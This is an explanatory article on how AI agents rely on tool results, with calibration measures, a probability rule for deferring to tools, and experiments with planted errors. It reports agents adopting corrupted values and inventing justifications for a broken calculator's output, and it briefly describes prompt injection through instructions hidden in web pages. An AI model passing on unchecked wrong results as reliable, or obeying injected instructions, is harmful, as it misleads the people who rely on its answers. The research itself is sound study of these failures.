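# How AI agents trust the results of their tools, and what happens when a result is wrong

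## What it means for an agent to trust a tool

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, reads the result, and uses it to choose the next action. Many of these actions are calls to tools, which are programs outside the model such as a search engine, a code interpreter, a database, or a second language model that does part of the job. The text or data a tool returns is called the tool result. Tools let a model answer questions about events after its training and do calculations it would otherwise get wrong. But tools sometimes return wrong results, and agents often pass these on to the user without checking them. Most of the research on when and why this happens dates from 2026.

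### The loop, and what comes back from a call

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, described the loop in a form that many later agents follow. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ (a tool result, for instance) and picks an action $a_t$ on the basis of its context, which is everything so far:

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Some of the actions are "thoughts", passages of reasoning that join the context but change nothing outside the model. A tool result and anything the model writes about it therefore stay in the context for the rest of the task. If the result is wrong, later steps build on both the error and what the model wrote about it.

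The design was meant to make models rely on outside information. Yao and colleagues tested it on PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time, with a simple Wikipedia lookup as the tool. They then read 50 wrong answers from the agent and 50 from the same model reasoning without tools. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without tools and none of the agent's. But 23% of the agent's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful, which the model had trouble recovering from. Relying on tools is usually a good idea, but it moves some of the risk from the model's memory to the tool.

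The result a model receives from a tool call is very plain. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, documentation for developers who use its Claude models, gives the sample result of a weather lookup as the string "15 degrees". The string arrives in a block labeled "tool_result", inside a message with the role "user", the same role used for whatever a person types. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of a standard for connecting models to tools, has a slightly fuller example: New York, 72°F, partly cloudy. Neither example includes the weather station that took the reading or how often the service is wrong.

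The Model Context Protocol standard lists optional annotations for a result's intended audience, priority and time of last modification, but none for reliability. A tool can also publish a schema, a description of the form its results must take, and the software that runs the agent can check each result against it. This check catches a temperature that arrives as a word, but not 225 degrees where the true figure is 22.5, since both are numbers. Web search gives the model a little more evidence of reliability, because results normally come with a title and an address, which may let the model distinguish more careful sites from less careful ones. To test whether agents use explicit reliability labels, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) had to add the labels themselves in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*.

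### One wrong exchange rate

Suppose the manager of a shop in Chicago asks an agent what 40 chairs from an Italian supplier will cost in dollars. The agent makes three calls:

1. It asks a currency service for the price of a euro. The service returns 1.71 dollars. The true rate in this invented case is 1.17, and somebody upstream has swapped two digits.
2. It looks up the supplier's price list and gets the correct price, €85 a chair.
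3. It runs 40 × 85 × 1.71 in a code interpreter and gets 5,814.

The agent then tells the manager that the chairs will cost $5,814. The right answer is $3,978, so the quote is 46% too high. Two of the three calls worked, and the last one makes the total look more reliable than it is, because it did a correct calculation with the wrong exchange rate. By then the rate is one number in a line of code, and nothing in the code shows that it came from a single lookup that nobody checked.

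The rate here is a load-bearing result, one on which the final answer depends. Had the manager asked for the total in euros, the same mistake would have done no harm. Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, put this idea into a formula. Write $o$ for the result that the tool returned, $o^*$ for the result that it should have returned, $d$ for the distance between them and $s$ for the quality of the final answer $\hat{y}$. An error matters when it exceeds a tolerance $\epsilon$ beyond which the answer gets worse:

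$$d(o, o^*) > \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; s(\hat{y} \mid o) < s(\hat{y} \mid o^*)$$

No shop manager would care about a rate of 1.171, which would make the total $3.40 too high, but a rate of 1.71 is far outside any sensible tolerance.

Sun and colleagues also distinguish three sources of such an error. The agent may have sent a bad input (it asked for the price of a pound). It may have lacked some context (it needed the rate for the delivery date, and nobody had mentioned the date). Or the tool may be faulty, as in the example. Any of these can give the agent an equally believable number with two decimals.

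Here, trusting a tool means believing the content of its results. An agent can also go wrong by obeying a result, as when an attacker hides an instruction in a web page and the agent carries it out. This is a separate security problem, called prompt injection, and an agent that checked every fact could still follow the hidden instruction.

### Trust calibration

The idea that a person can trust a machine too much or too little comes from research on pilots, ship's crews and factory operators. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the automation's capability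 is overtrust, which leads to misuse, and trust that falls short of it is distrust, which leads to disuse. In one of the review's examples of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In an example of distrust, paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

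For AI agents, the usual terms are over-reliance and under-reliance. It makes sense to describe behaviour rather than attitudes here, because we can observe that a language model copied a number without settling whether it has attitudes. Trust calibration, for an agent, is then the match between how far it relies on a tool and how reliable that tool is. The agent in the chair example over-relied on the currency service. It would have under-relied if the service had returned the correct rate of 1.17 and the agent had instead used 1.08, a rate it remembered from its training data. The quote would then have been $306 too low.

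Lee and See add two further properties that also apply to agents. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between better and worse automation. If an agent has two search tools, one right 95% of the time and the other 55%, and it expects each to be right 75% of the time, its trust is well calibrated on average but too low for the first tool and too high for the second. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. For example, a search tool may be excellent on capital cities and poor on this morning's prices, or it may have worked until noon and returned stale pages since.

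In the older research, Lee and See stress that trust is only one influence on reliance, since operators may trust a machine but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it is more trouble than it is worth. Circumstances may also lead an agent to use a result it doesn't much trust, for example when it has no second source to consult or can make only a limited number of calls. An agent's use of a result in the newer experiments therefore doesn't prove that it gave the result much credence.

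It doesn't prove over-reliance either. Agents have tools so that they can learn things the model doesn't know, and a model with no idea of today's exchange rate has little choice but to take the one it gets. Yang and colleagues therefore report two figures. The adoption rate is how often an agent that has seen a corrupted value carries it into its final answer. The override rate is the same figure for questions that the model answers correctly without the tool. Measures of the opposite failure are less common, but *When Tools Lie* (2026), a study of agents that solve mathematical problems, reports a "false-distrust" rate, which is how often agents wrongly flag valid tool results while verifying their work.

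Ordinary benchmarks of tool use don't help much in studying this kind of trust. Yang and colleagues point out that they mostly test whether an agent picks a suitable tool, calls it properly and finishes the task, on the assumption that the tool returns correct values. An agent could therefore believe every result without losing marks.

### Confidence calibration

A second kind of calibration, confidence calibration, is the match between the confidence an agent states in its answers and how often those answers are right. If a well-calibrated agent states 80% confidence on each of a hundred answers, about eighty of them should be right. Researchers usually get the confidence by asking the agent for it. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, for example, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) have their agents write a number from 0 to 100 next to each answer.

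Two scores are standard. For $N$ answers, let $q_i$ be the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the average squared gap:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i - y_i)^2$$

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence (Xuan and colleagues use ten) and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there. With $n_b$ answers in bin $b$:

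$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Lower is better for both, and 0 is the best possible score. Here are five invented answers from one agent:

| Answer | Stated confidence | Right? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | no | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.6 | yes | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.6 | no | 0.36 |

The squared gaps add up to 1.35, so the Brier score is 0.27. That is slightly worse than the 0.25 the agent would have earned by stating 50% every time, and most of the damage comes from answer 3, where it was sure and wrong. For the ECE there are two occupied bins. In the upper one the agent stated 0.9 and got two out of three, a gap of 0.233. In the lower one it stated 0.6 and got one out of two, a gap of 0.1. Weighting by the number of answers gives 3/5 × 0.233 + 2/5 × 0.1 = 0.18. (Nobody should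 compute an ECE from five answers in earnest, since with so few in each bin it is mostly noise.)

The two scores can disagree, which is why papers tend to report both. Suppose the agent had stated 0.6 for all five answers. Three of the five are right, so its ECE would be a perfect 0, but its confidence wouldn't help the user tell which answers to doubt. If it had instead stated 0.9 on the three right answers and 0.1 on the two wrong ones, its confidence would be far more useful, yet its ECE would rise to 0.10. The Brier score correctly ranks the second case as better, at 0.01 compared with 0.24 for the first.

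Xuan and colleagues also use two narrower measures. One is the mean confidence on wrong answers, which is 0.75 for the agent in the table. The other, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The agent's AUROC is 0.58, and guessing would give 0.5.

An agent can be well calibrated in its stated confidence but not in its reliance on a tool, or the reverse. Suppose a search tool answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, and a model knows the answers to 20 of the other 40. One agent copies every result and states 60% confidence each time. Its ECE is 0, but it has over-relied on the tool, because it replaced 20 answers it knew with wrong ones. Another agent accepts the 60 correct results, rejects the 40 wrong ones and answers those questions from memory, so it gets 80 right. It relies on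 the tool almost perfectly, but it states 99% confidence throughout, for an ECE of 0.19, and its user can't tell which fifth of the answers to check. Training agents to report accurate confidence would fix the second agent's overconfidence but not the first agent's over-reliance.

### Loud and silent failures

Some tool failures, such as a refused permission, are loud, meaning that the agent gets an explicit sign that something went wrong. Anthropic's documentation describes an "is_error" field that a developer can set to true when a tool breaks, with a sample message stating that the weather service is unavailable. According to the documentation, Claude will then tell the user about the problem or, if its own request was at fault, retry two or three times with corrections. Model Context Protocol has a similar flag for failed calls and recommends showing the model the error text so that it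 can correct itself.

In a silent failure, the result looks normal but is wrong or incomplete. The currency service in the chair example returned 1.71 with no error flag because the software detected no problem with the call. A database query also fails silently if it returns only the first 50 of 400 rows without indicating that it stopped early, even though those rows are correct.

Sun and colleagues explain that to recover from a failure, an agent has to notice it, work out which tool or input caused it, and choose a remedy. An explicit error message can settle all three at once, while a silent failure leaves all three to the model. The model then has only indirect clues: the number doesn't fit what it remembers, two tools disagree, or the same query gives a different answer the second time. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), a study of agents that analyse data, uses the term "blind compliance"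 for adopting a corrupted conclusion without detecting the problem or checking. Loud failures can also lead to errors, since an agent that can't get a figure may still make one up, but the model has at least received the information it needs to do better.

### Evidence tools and verification tools

Xuan and colleagues sort tools by the kind of result they return. Evidence tools, such as web search and document retrieval, bring in outside information of uneven quality. Verification tools, such as code interpreters, calculators and symbolic solvers, run deterministically, so the same input gives the same output. Most other tools lie somewhere between. A second language model that summarises a report is probably closer to an evidence tool, since its summary can contain mistakes without triggering an error message. In a pilot with one small model, Xuan and colleagues found that search made agents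 more confident in their wrong answers, while a code interpreter made them less confident in them.

"Verification" overstates what these tools do, since a code interpreter can at best guarantee that its output follows from its input. Sun and colleagues observe that most errors from deterministic tools start in the input, and while a malformed input usually triggers a message, a well-formed input with the wrong content does not. The agent in the chair example could have run its multiplication a hundred times and got 5,814 every time. To catch the mistake, it needed a second source for the exchange rate, or a rough memory of what a euro costs, and a reason to trust either over the number already in its context.

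## How much a tool result should be believed: the theory

Whether an agent should prefer its own answer to a tool's depends mostly on how often each is right. Under a few assumptions, elementary probability gives an exact rule for choosing between the two. Similar arithmetic shows when a result is worth checking and how likely an error is to reach the user. The numbers in the worked examples are invented.

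### When the agent and the tool disagree

Suppose a model would give one answer from memory and a tool returns a different one. Let $p$ be the probability that the model's answer is right, and $r$ the probability that the tool's is. Assume that the question has one right answer and $k$ wrong ones, that the model and the tool make mistakes independently, and that each, when wrong, is equally likely to give any of the wrong answers. Assume also that every candidate answer is equally likely to be right before either one answers.

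The disagreement then has three possible explanations, with these relative weights:

$$\text{model right, tool wrong: } \frac{p(1-r)}{k}$$

$$\text{tool right, model wrong: } \frac{(1-p)\,r}{k}$$

$$\text{both wrong: } \frac{(1-p)(1-r)(k-1)}{k^2}$$

To get the odds in favour of the model's answer, divide its weight by the tool's. The number of wrong answers cancels:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-r}{r}$$

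The odds drop below 1 exactly when $r$ exceeds $p$. So the agent should defer to the tool when the tool is more reliable than its own memory, and otherwise keep its own answer. Here is how the probabilities come out for a model that is right 90% of the time, when there are many possible wrong answers:

| Tool's reliability | Model's answer is right | Tool's answer is right | Neither is right |
|---|---|---|---|
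| 0.80 | 64% | 29% | 7% |
| 0.91 | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 8% | 91% | 1% |

With the 80% tool, the odds are 9 × 0.25, or 2.25 to 1, in favour of the model's own answer. With the 99% tool, they are 11 to 1 in favour of the tool's answer, so the agent should defer to it.

In the middle row, the agent should use the tool's answer but state only about 50% confidence in it. The tool is right 91% of the time in general, but their disagreement is evidence that something has gone wrong. An agent that correctly defers to the tool but states the tool's usual reliability as its confidence will be overconfident in these cases.

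Agreement, by contrast, makes a result more believable, because two independent mistakes rarely coincide. If the model and the 80% tool independently give the same answer, and there are 100 possible wrong answers, that answer is right 99.97% of the time, which is why an independent second source is so useful.

### Why asking the same source again doesn't help

An agent in doubt may simply repeat its call. If the tool reads from the same faulty record both times, it returns the same value whether the value is true or false, and the second result leaves the odds where they were. (Repeating a call does help when a tool fails at random.)

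Two different sources can also share an error, as when two news sites run the same agency report. Let $g$ be the probability that the second result merely copies the first, and suppose that otherwise it comes from an independent source of the same reliability. If the second result matches the first, the odds shift towards the tool's value by a factor of

$$\frac{g + (1-g)\,r}{g + (1-g)(1-r)/k}$$

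For an 80% tool and 100 wrong answers, the factor is 400 if the sources are fully independent, 1.8 if there is an even chance that the second copied the first, and 1 if copying is certain. In the example above, the odds favored the model's answer by 2.25 to 1. An independent second source would change the odds to 178 to 1 in favor of the tool's value. A second source with an even chance of being a copy would still leave the model's answer ahead, by 1.25 to 1. So an agent that finds the same figure on five websites has learned very little unless it knows where those sites got it.

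The model's memory may not be independent of search results either. Models learn from web pages, and a search tool may return the same pages or others that repeat their mistakes. Agreement between memory and search then looks like confirmation, even though both come from the same error.

### Errors that cluster

The weakest assumption is probably that errors spread evenly over many values. Real mistakes cluster on particular values, such as last year's price or the previous holder of an office. Yang and colleagues used this to make their most plausible corrupted search results, in which a former German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, replaces the current one.

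Allowing for clusters of wrong answers means also multiplying the odds in the model's favour by the chance that a wrong tool would give this particular answer, divided by the chance that a wrong model would give the answer it gave. Suppose a model names the person who held an office when its training ended, and a search names someone new. The model is right 90% of the time overall and the tool 80%, so the basic rule favours the model's memory by 2.25 to 1. But nine in ten of the model's mistakes about offices may come from naming the predecessor, while a faulty search would name this particular newcomer only one time in a hundred. The odds for memory become 2.25 × 0.01/0.9, which is 40 to 1 in favour of the search result. A tool's answer can therefore be more likely to be right even when the tool is wrong more often than the model.

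The same reasoning can justify doubting a tool. In the example of the Italian chairs, the service returned 1.71 dollars to the euro instead of 1.17. A model's memory of rates between about 1.05 and 1.25 can't establish today's rate, but it is good reason to doubt 1.71 and no reason to doubt 1.17. Swapped digits are a common fault in data, and a model's memory of a major currency's exchange rate is unlikely to be off by half.

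### Averages and single questions

If an agent knows only the average reliability of its memory and its tool, the rule helps it little. The agent can match the tool's accuracy by copying every result or the model's own accuracy by ignoring every result, but no policy for settling conflicts beats the better of the two. To do better, the agent has to recognise the questions on which the usually weaker source is right.

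Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, provide a real example with small models, Qwen2.5 in sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The task was to sort scientific papers into 40 subject categories. The tool was a graph neural network, a model that makes predictions from a network of links, here the citations between papers. Wang and Vemuri compared the 7-billion-parameter model without a tool, the graph network by itself, and an agent that could call the graph network. They also tested a separate agent with a simpler tool that looked up the categories of linked papers. The table shows the share of papers that each one sorted correctly, grouped by how many of a paper's neighbours in the network belong to the same category:

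| Neighbours in the same category | Model alone | Graph network | Agent with graph network | Agent with neighbour look-up | At least one agent or the model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| Some | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Most | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

The agent's answer matched the graph network's between 97.6% and 99.2% of the time. Wang and Vemuri call this blind deference, but the graph network was more accurate than the model alone in every group, so deferring to it follows the rule if only average accuracy is considered. Their 1.5-billion-parameter agent followed the tool only about 60% of the time, and its accuracy was 0.12 to 0.28 below the tool's, so ignoring a tool more often doesn't by itself show better judgement.

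The last column best supports their criticism. For papers whose neighbours mostly share their category, some available method got 93% right while the agent got 71%. Wang and Vemuri stress that the agent kept deferring although the neighbour look-up did better in this group. But in their set-up the look-up belonged to the other agent, so the comparison measures how much a better choice of tool would gain. It doesn't show that the agent turned down a better source.

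The agent did ignore some relevant information. The graph network's tool also offered an anomaly score that flags papers the network has probably misclassified, and the agent could make up to six calls. In 83% of cases it made one call, took the category and never looked at the score.

It is less clear how much such warnings could have helped the agent. Wang and Vemuri tried to predict which method to trust for each paper from four other signals, including the graph network's stated confidence and how far a paper's neighbours agreed with one another. Their best estimates recovered only a sixth to a third of the available improvement. An agent may therefore lack the information to judge its tool well, even when it tries to.

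### When a result is worth checking

Using a result and checking it are separate decisions, and an agent can be right to defer to a tool and wrong not to verify what it returned. A check pays off only if the result is wrong, the check catches the mistake, and the mistake would have cost something. Let $e$ be the chance of an error, $h$ the chance that the check catches it, $L$ the loss avoided by catching it, and $c$ the cost of the check. The agent should check when

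$$e \times h \times L > c$$

Suppose the currency service in the chair example is wrong 1% of the time, a second service would expose 95% of those errors, and a badly wrong quote would cost the shop manager $600 in lost profit. Checking the rate with the second service is then worth 0.01 × 0.95 × $600, or $5.70. If the check costs five cents in fees and delay, the agent should make it, even if the first service is wrong only once in 11,000 calls. If the manager were just curious and an error would do 50 cents' worth of harm, the check would be worth about half a cent and the agent should skip it.

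The term $h$ depends on the kind of error. Running the multiplication a second time will almost never expose a wrong exchange rate, so that check is useless here even if it takes no effort, and an agent can run many checks like it without being any safer.

The term $e$ changes as the agent learns more. Before the agent sees a result from a tool that is right 99% of the time, the chance that the result will be wrong is 1%. If the result contradicts the agent's memory, and that memory is right 90% of the time, the chance rises to 9%. The agent should still defer to the tool, but a check is now worth nine times as much. Under this rule, an agent should focus its checks on results that conflict with its memory and results that a lot depends on.

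Checks also raise false alarms, so how an agent responds to a conflict matters about as much as whether it finds one. Suppose the second service disagrees with 5% of correct rates. With an error rate of 1%, checking 1,000 results would catch 9.5 errors and wrongly flag 49.5 correct rates, so 84% of the alarms would be false. An agent that discarded every flagged result would do more harm than good. If it instead responded to each alarm with one more five-cent look-up, the false alarms would add only about a quarter of a cent to the average cost of a check.

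### How an error reaches the final answer

A corrupted result spoils the final answer only if the answer depends on it, the agent doesn't detect the problem when the result arrives, and the agent doesn't correct it later. If $b$, $u$ and $v$ are the probabilities of these three conditions, then

$$P(\text{wrong final answer} \mid \text{wrong result}) = b \times u \times v$$

With values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the probability is 0.34, so about one wrong result in three would ruin the answer. (Researchers have since measured how often planted errors survive in longer tasks, and these three values are only for illustration.)

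A long task gives errors many opportunities. If each call has a 1% chance of returning something wrong, the chance of at least one wrong result in $n$ calls is

$$1 - 0.99^{\,n}$$

Over 50 calls, the chance of at least one wrong result is 39%. Under the assumptions above, most of those errors would do no harm. Each call has a 0.01 × 0.34 chance of spoiling the answer, which adds up to about 15% over 50 calls. In practice, many calls in a long task are exploratory, and the answer doesn't depend on them. If it depended on only one result in five, the figure would be about 4%.

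These sums depend on several kinds of independence, and real agents probably violate all of them.

Some errors are easier to notice than others. Suppose half of all errors are glaring and half are subtle. The agent misses 40% of the glaring ones at first and fails to correct 20% of those later, and it never catches a subtle one. Averaged over the two kinds, the chance of missing an error at first is still 0.7 and the chance of failing to correct it later is still 0.6. Multiplying these averages gives 0.42, but the actual chance that an error gets through both stages is 0.54. As before, the answer depends on 80% of results, so a wrong result now spoils the answer 43% of the time. An experimenter can avoid this underestimate by measuring later correction only among the errors that the agent missed at first, since the product is then exact.

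Errors also come in bursts. A currency service that is wrong on 1% of calls may be wrong all day on one day in a hundred. A 50-call task that relied on it would then get wrong results 1% of the time, far less than the 39% expected if errors were independent, but every call on the bad day would be wrong. The agent might not detect the problem by comparing the service's results with one another, because they could all agree.

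A wrong result can also change what the agent does next. If a search returns the wrong company's name, the agent will look up that company's accounts, directors and address. Each of these later results may be accurate, but they support the mistake because the agent chose what to look up based on it. When an error occurs near the start of a task, the agent has more time to notice it, but the error also has more time to affect the evidence the agent would use to check it.

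### Why agents accept results

People have several explanations for why agents accept wrong results, and they lead to different predictions:

| Proposed cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Tools were nearly always right during training | Agents accept a value more readily as a tool result than in another form |
| Training rewarded faithfulness to supplied text | Agents accept a value about equally from tools, users and documents |
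| Results carry no information about reliability | Agents accept far fewer bad results once these carry a warning label |
| Tools usually do know better | Agents accept results on unfamiliar matters and resist them on familiar ones |

The deference rule explains how training with reliable tools could make an agent trust tools too much. Suppose a model that is right 90% of the time trains with a tool that is right 99.9% of the time. When they conflict, the model would be rewarded for keeping its own answer in fewer than one case in a hundred. Training would teach it to copy the tool, which is the correct policy for that tool. The same habit causes errors when the agent uses a tool that is right only 80% of the time.

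Staying faithful to supplied text is another habit that usually helps. A developer who asks a model to summarise a contract doesn't want it to add clauses from other contracts it has seen. But a model trained to do this might treat a mistaken search result the same way, and report it accurately instead of correcting it.

Yang and colleagues ran an experiment that helps to separate these two explanations. They gave six models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma-4-31B, the same kinds of corrupted content in three forms: as a tool result, as information from the user, and under a heading that marked it as context. These are the average adoption rates:

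| Corrupted content | Tool result | From the user | Under a context heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Summaries by a second model | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Output of a code interpreter | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

The form made little difference for search results and summaries, though adoption was somewhat higher under the context heading. This fits the explanation that models stay faithful to the text they are given, and it suggests that those errors have little to do with tools as such. The form made an enormous difference for code output, as one would expect if models had learned to trust code interpreters in particular.

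That second finding does not settle whether models acquire trust in tools during training. As Yang and colleagues note, the conditions also differed in whether the model had access to a tool and in how the exchange was structured. Something about calling the tool clearly matters, but the cause could be division of labour instead of trust acquired in training. An agent that has just passed a sum to an interpreter may not redo it, while a model that receives the sum along with somebody's answer may simply work it out.

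Missing reliability information seems to explain only a small part of the problem. When Yang and colleagues labelled corrupted search results "Low" in reliability and told the same six models to consider the labels, average adoption fell from 75.4% to 70.3%. With a numerical score of 0.10, it fell to 71.5%. Without a tool, these models answered between 38% and 68% of the questions correctly. If they had taken 0.10 to mean that a result had a 10% chance of being right and followed the deference rule, they would have kept their own answer almost whenever they had one. Perhaps such a label has little effect on a model that never learned during training what it implies.

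Some evidence supports the idea that agents defer to tools because tools usually know better. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, agents adopted corrupted search results more often for facts that change quickly than for facts that never change. They also adopted more false claims about papers published after the models' training data ended than about earlier papers. But even for facts that never change, where a search has the least to add, corrupted results displaced more than half of the answers the models got right without a tool.

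The agents' trust in their tools is partly defensible. The experimenters corrupted the relevant content on purpose, while an agent's expectations presumably come from conditions in which tools mostly work. The 14 models in the main experiment solved about 85% of the arithmetic problems on their own. If a code interpreter is right 999 times in 1,000 in ordinary use, a model with that accuracy should favor the interpreter's answer over its own by odds of about 176 to 1. Frequent adoption of wrong results in an experiment therefore doesn't prove that the agent's general policy is unreasonable, though it does show that the policy fails when a particular tool goes bad and that the agent gives too little weight to signs of the failure.

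The prompt can also be a cause. Wang and Vemuri's prompt told the agent to consult its tools before answering, so, as they point out, they measured what the agent did with a result, not whether it chose to ask for one. An agent might still take such an instruction as a hint to use whatever comes back.

None of these comparisons traces the acceptance of tool results back to the training data. A direct test would train copies of one model from the start with tools of different reliability, then give each copy the same wrong result. Yang and colleagues gave finished models additional training, which had small and inconsistent effects on adoption. That doesn't identify the origin, because a habit that is hard to train away could have come from any of these causes.

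### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that the company trains its models to follow the document's principles, and that models in use don't yet fully reflect them. These documents could shape both what a model learns about tools and what users can fairly expect from it.

OpenAI's Model Spec centres on a "chain of command", which *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a framework for deciding which instructions apply. The first version, from 2024, ranked tools below the platform, the developer and the user. According to the passage quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, models were to assume that tool outputs contain untrusted data, and to treat any instructions inside them as information. This is a sensible defence against prompt injection, but it doesn't address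 how reliable the information is.

In October 2025 OpenAI began allowing models to treat relevant tool outputs as having "implicit authority" in some cases, provided that this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects, according to its *Model Release Notes*. For example, an agent that a user has asked to follow the installation steps on a web page needs some permission to do what the page says. This authority again concerns instructions, and a page that has it may still give the wrong version number.

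Two later changes to OpenAI's Model Spec bear more directly on belief. In August 2026 the company clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". On October 29 it reorganised the document around five values, as announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the revised framework calls for models to be transparent about what they know and don't know, and OpenAI acknowledges that current models don't fully reflect the framework. In the chair example, this transparency would seem to require the agent to tell the manager that the quote rests on a single look-up of the exchange rate.

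In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator thezvi compares the old and new texts and judges that the chain of command stayed much the same. The comparison reproduces a new example about a fact that a model has learned from a tool. A user asks for a chicken pad Thai, and an old order confirmation email in the available context mentions the user's severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to mention the allergy and ask whether to add a note before it orders. It counts both ignoring the email and adding the note without asking as mistakes. The example is mainly about the proper use of personal information, but asking the user is also a very easy way to check a fact that could be out of date and would be dangerous to get wrong.

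Anthropic relies more on judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contrasts clear rules, which are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, with good judgement that a model can apply in context. It also lists a model's limited knowledge of the context it operates in among the causes of bad behaviour. This applies to an agent that doesn't know how often its search tool is wrong. Good judgement can't supply the missing value of $r$, but a developer could. Anthropic says it may give Claude supplementary guidelines on topics such as tool integrations, which often contain detailed knowledge that Claude lacks by default. A tool's error rate would be an obvious thing to include in them.

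## Experiments that give an agent one wrong result

The most direct way to measure over-reliance is to change one tool result, leave everything else alone, and look at the agent's answer. The experimenter knows both the right value and the planted one, so can usually tell easily which one the agent used. These experiments can't show how often tools go wrong in ordinary use, and their results depend heavily on how the experimenter made the error.

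### A broken calculator

Sun and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2024, on models that are now several generations old. They generated 300 problems such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with three whole numbers and two operations, and pasted a calculator's result into the prompt, so the models didn't call the calculator themselves. In the "broken" version, they replaced a digit, added or removed digits, or flipped the sign, so a correct result of 25 could become 21, 205 or −25. They asked the models to refer to the tool's output, write out their reasoning and then answer.

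| Model | Best score without a calculator | Correct calculator | Broken calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3% | 98.7% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4 | 89.7% | 97.7% | 76.0% |
| Command-R | 63.3% | 86.3% | 16.0% |
| Command-R+ | 77.3% | 93.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 90.3% | 98.3% | 83.7% |

All five models did worse with a broken calculator than with no calculator. They tended to copy the wrong number and invent a justification for it.

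Sun and colleagues then gave the models the easier job of accepting or rejecting the calculator's result. Half of the 600 results were wrong, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 and Gemini-1.5 each scored 92%, Command-R+ 83%, GPT-3.5 79% and Command-R 62%. GPT-3.5 could usually tell a good result from a bad one, although it had answered fewer than a quarter of the problems correctly with the broken calculator. Much of its failure seems to have come from not checking the results, although asking a model to accept or reject a result also hints that the result might be wrong. Adding a warning to the original prompt that the tool can make mistakes raised GPT-3.5's score from 23% to 53%, but did not raise Command-R's.

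Whether the models rejected a wrong result depended more on how many characters differed from the right answer than on how far off the number was. They rejected far fewer errors when the right answer was above a million. As with the exchange rate of 1.71, a model doesn't need to know the right answer to doubt a wrong one. The larger models rejected most wrong results even on problems they couldn't solve themselves.

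The same study also tested errors that had not been planted. A simulated household robot used an object detector and an action planner, both of which made mistakes. GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 Pro saw an image of the room and had to accept or reject each tool's output. Even with the most helpful prompts, their F1 scores (which penalise both missed errors and false alarms, with 100 as the best) reached only 65 for the planner and 69 for the detector. In this test, the models often rejected acceptable detections, including some with no mistakes.

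### Three tools with planted errors

In 2026, Yang and colleagues tested 14 models in an agent loop, where the model decided whether to call a tool and what to ask it.

The web search experiment used 418 factual questions. The agent wrote its own queries to a live search service, and another model rewrote the results to support a wrong answer chosen in advance. In the sub-agent experiment, where the agent delegates part of its work to a second language model, the task was to summarise three papers or novels by title. The agent received a five-sentence summary of each and never saw the original text. In the code interpreter experiment, the agent had to solve 300 single-operation problems to three decimal places, and the experimenters altered every number its code printed.

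They varied the plausibility of the errors. These are the averages across the 14 models, where the override rate covers only items that a model got right in at least two of three attempts without the tool:

| Tool | Planted error | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | A real value that was once right or is easily confused with the right one | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Search | The answer to an unrelated question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
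| Search | An invented name or an absurd number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | A false claim in place of the main one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | A false claim added to the true ones | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code interpreter | Number multiplied or divided by 1.01 to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code interpreter | Number multiplied or divided by 2.01 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

Agents adopted invented names and absurd numbers about three times as often as answers borrowed from other questions. This makes some sense, at least for the names, because someone called Teslan Fengrave could have become German chancellor last month, whereas "11", one of the borrowed answers, can't be the chancellor. Agents still adopted the borrowed answer in 12.6% of cases, which is harder to justify.

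The rates for different tools are not directly comparable, because a summary can leave a claim out. When six of the models received accurate summaries, the main claim reached their final answers only 68% of the time. The false claim reached them 39% of the time, more than half as often. The figures don't distinguish agents that dropped a false sentence for brevity from agents that spotted the mistake. The sub-agent averages are also the least certain, because the test used only 45 documents. The 95% interval for the main adoption rate is 32% to 49%.

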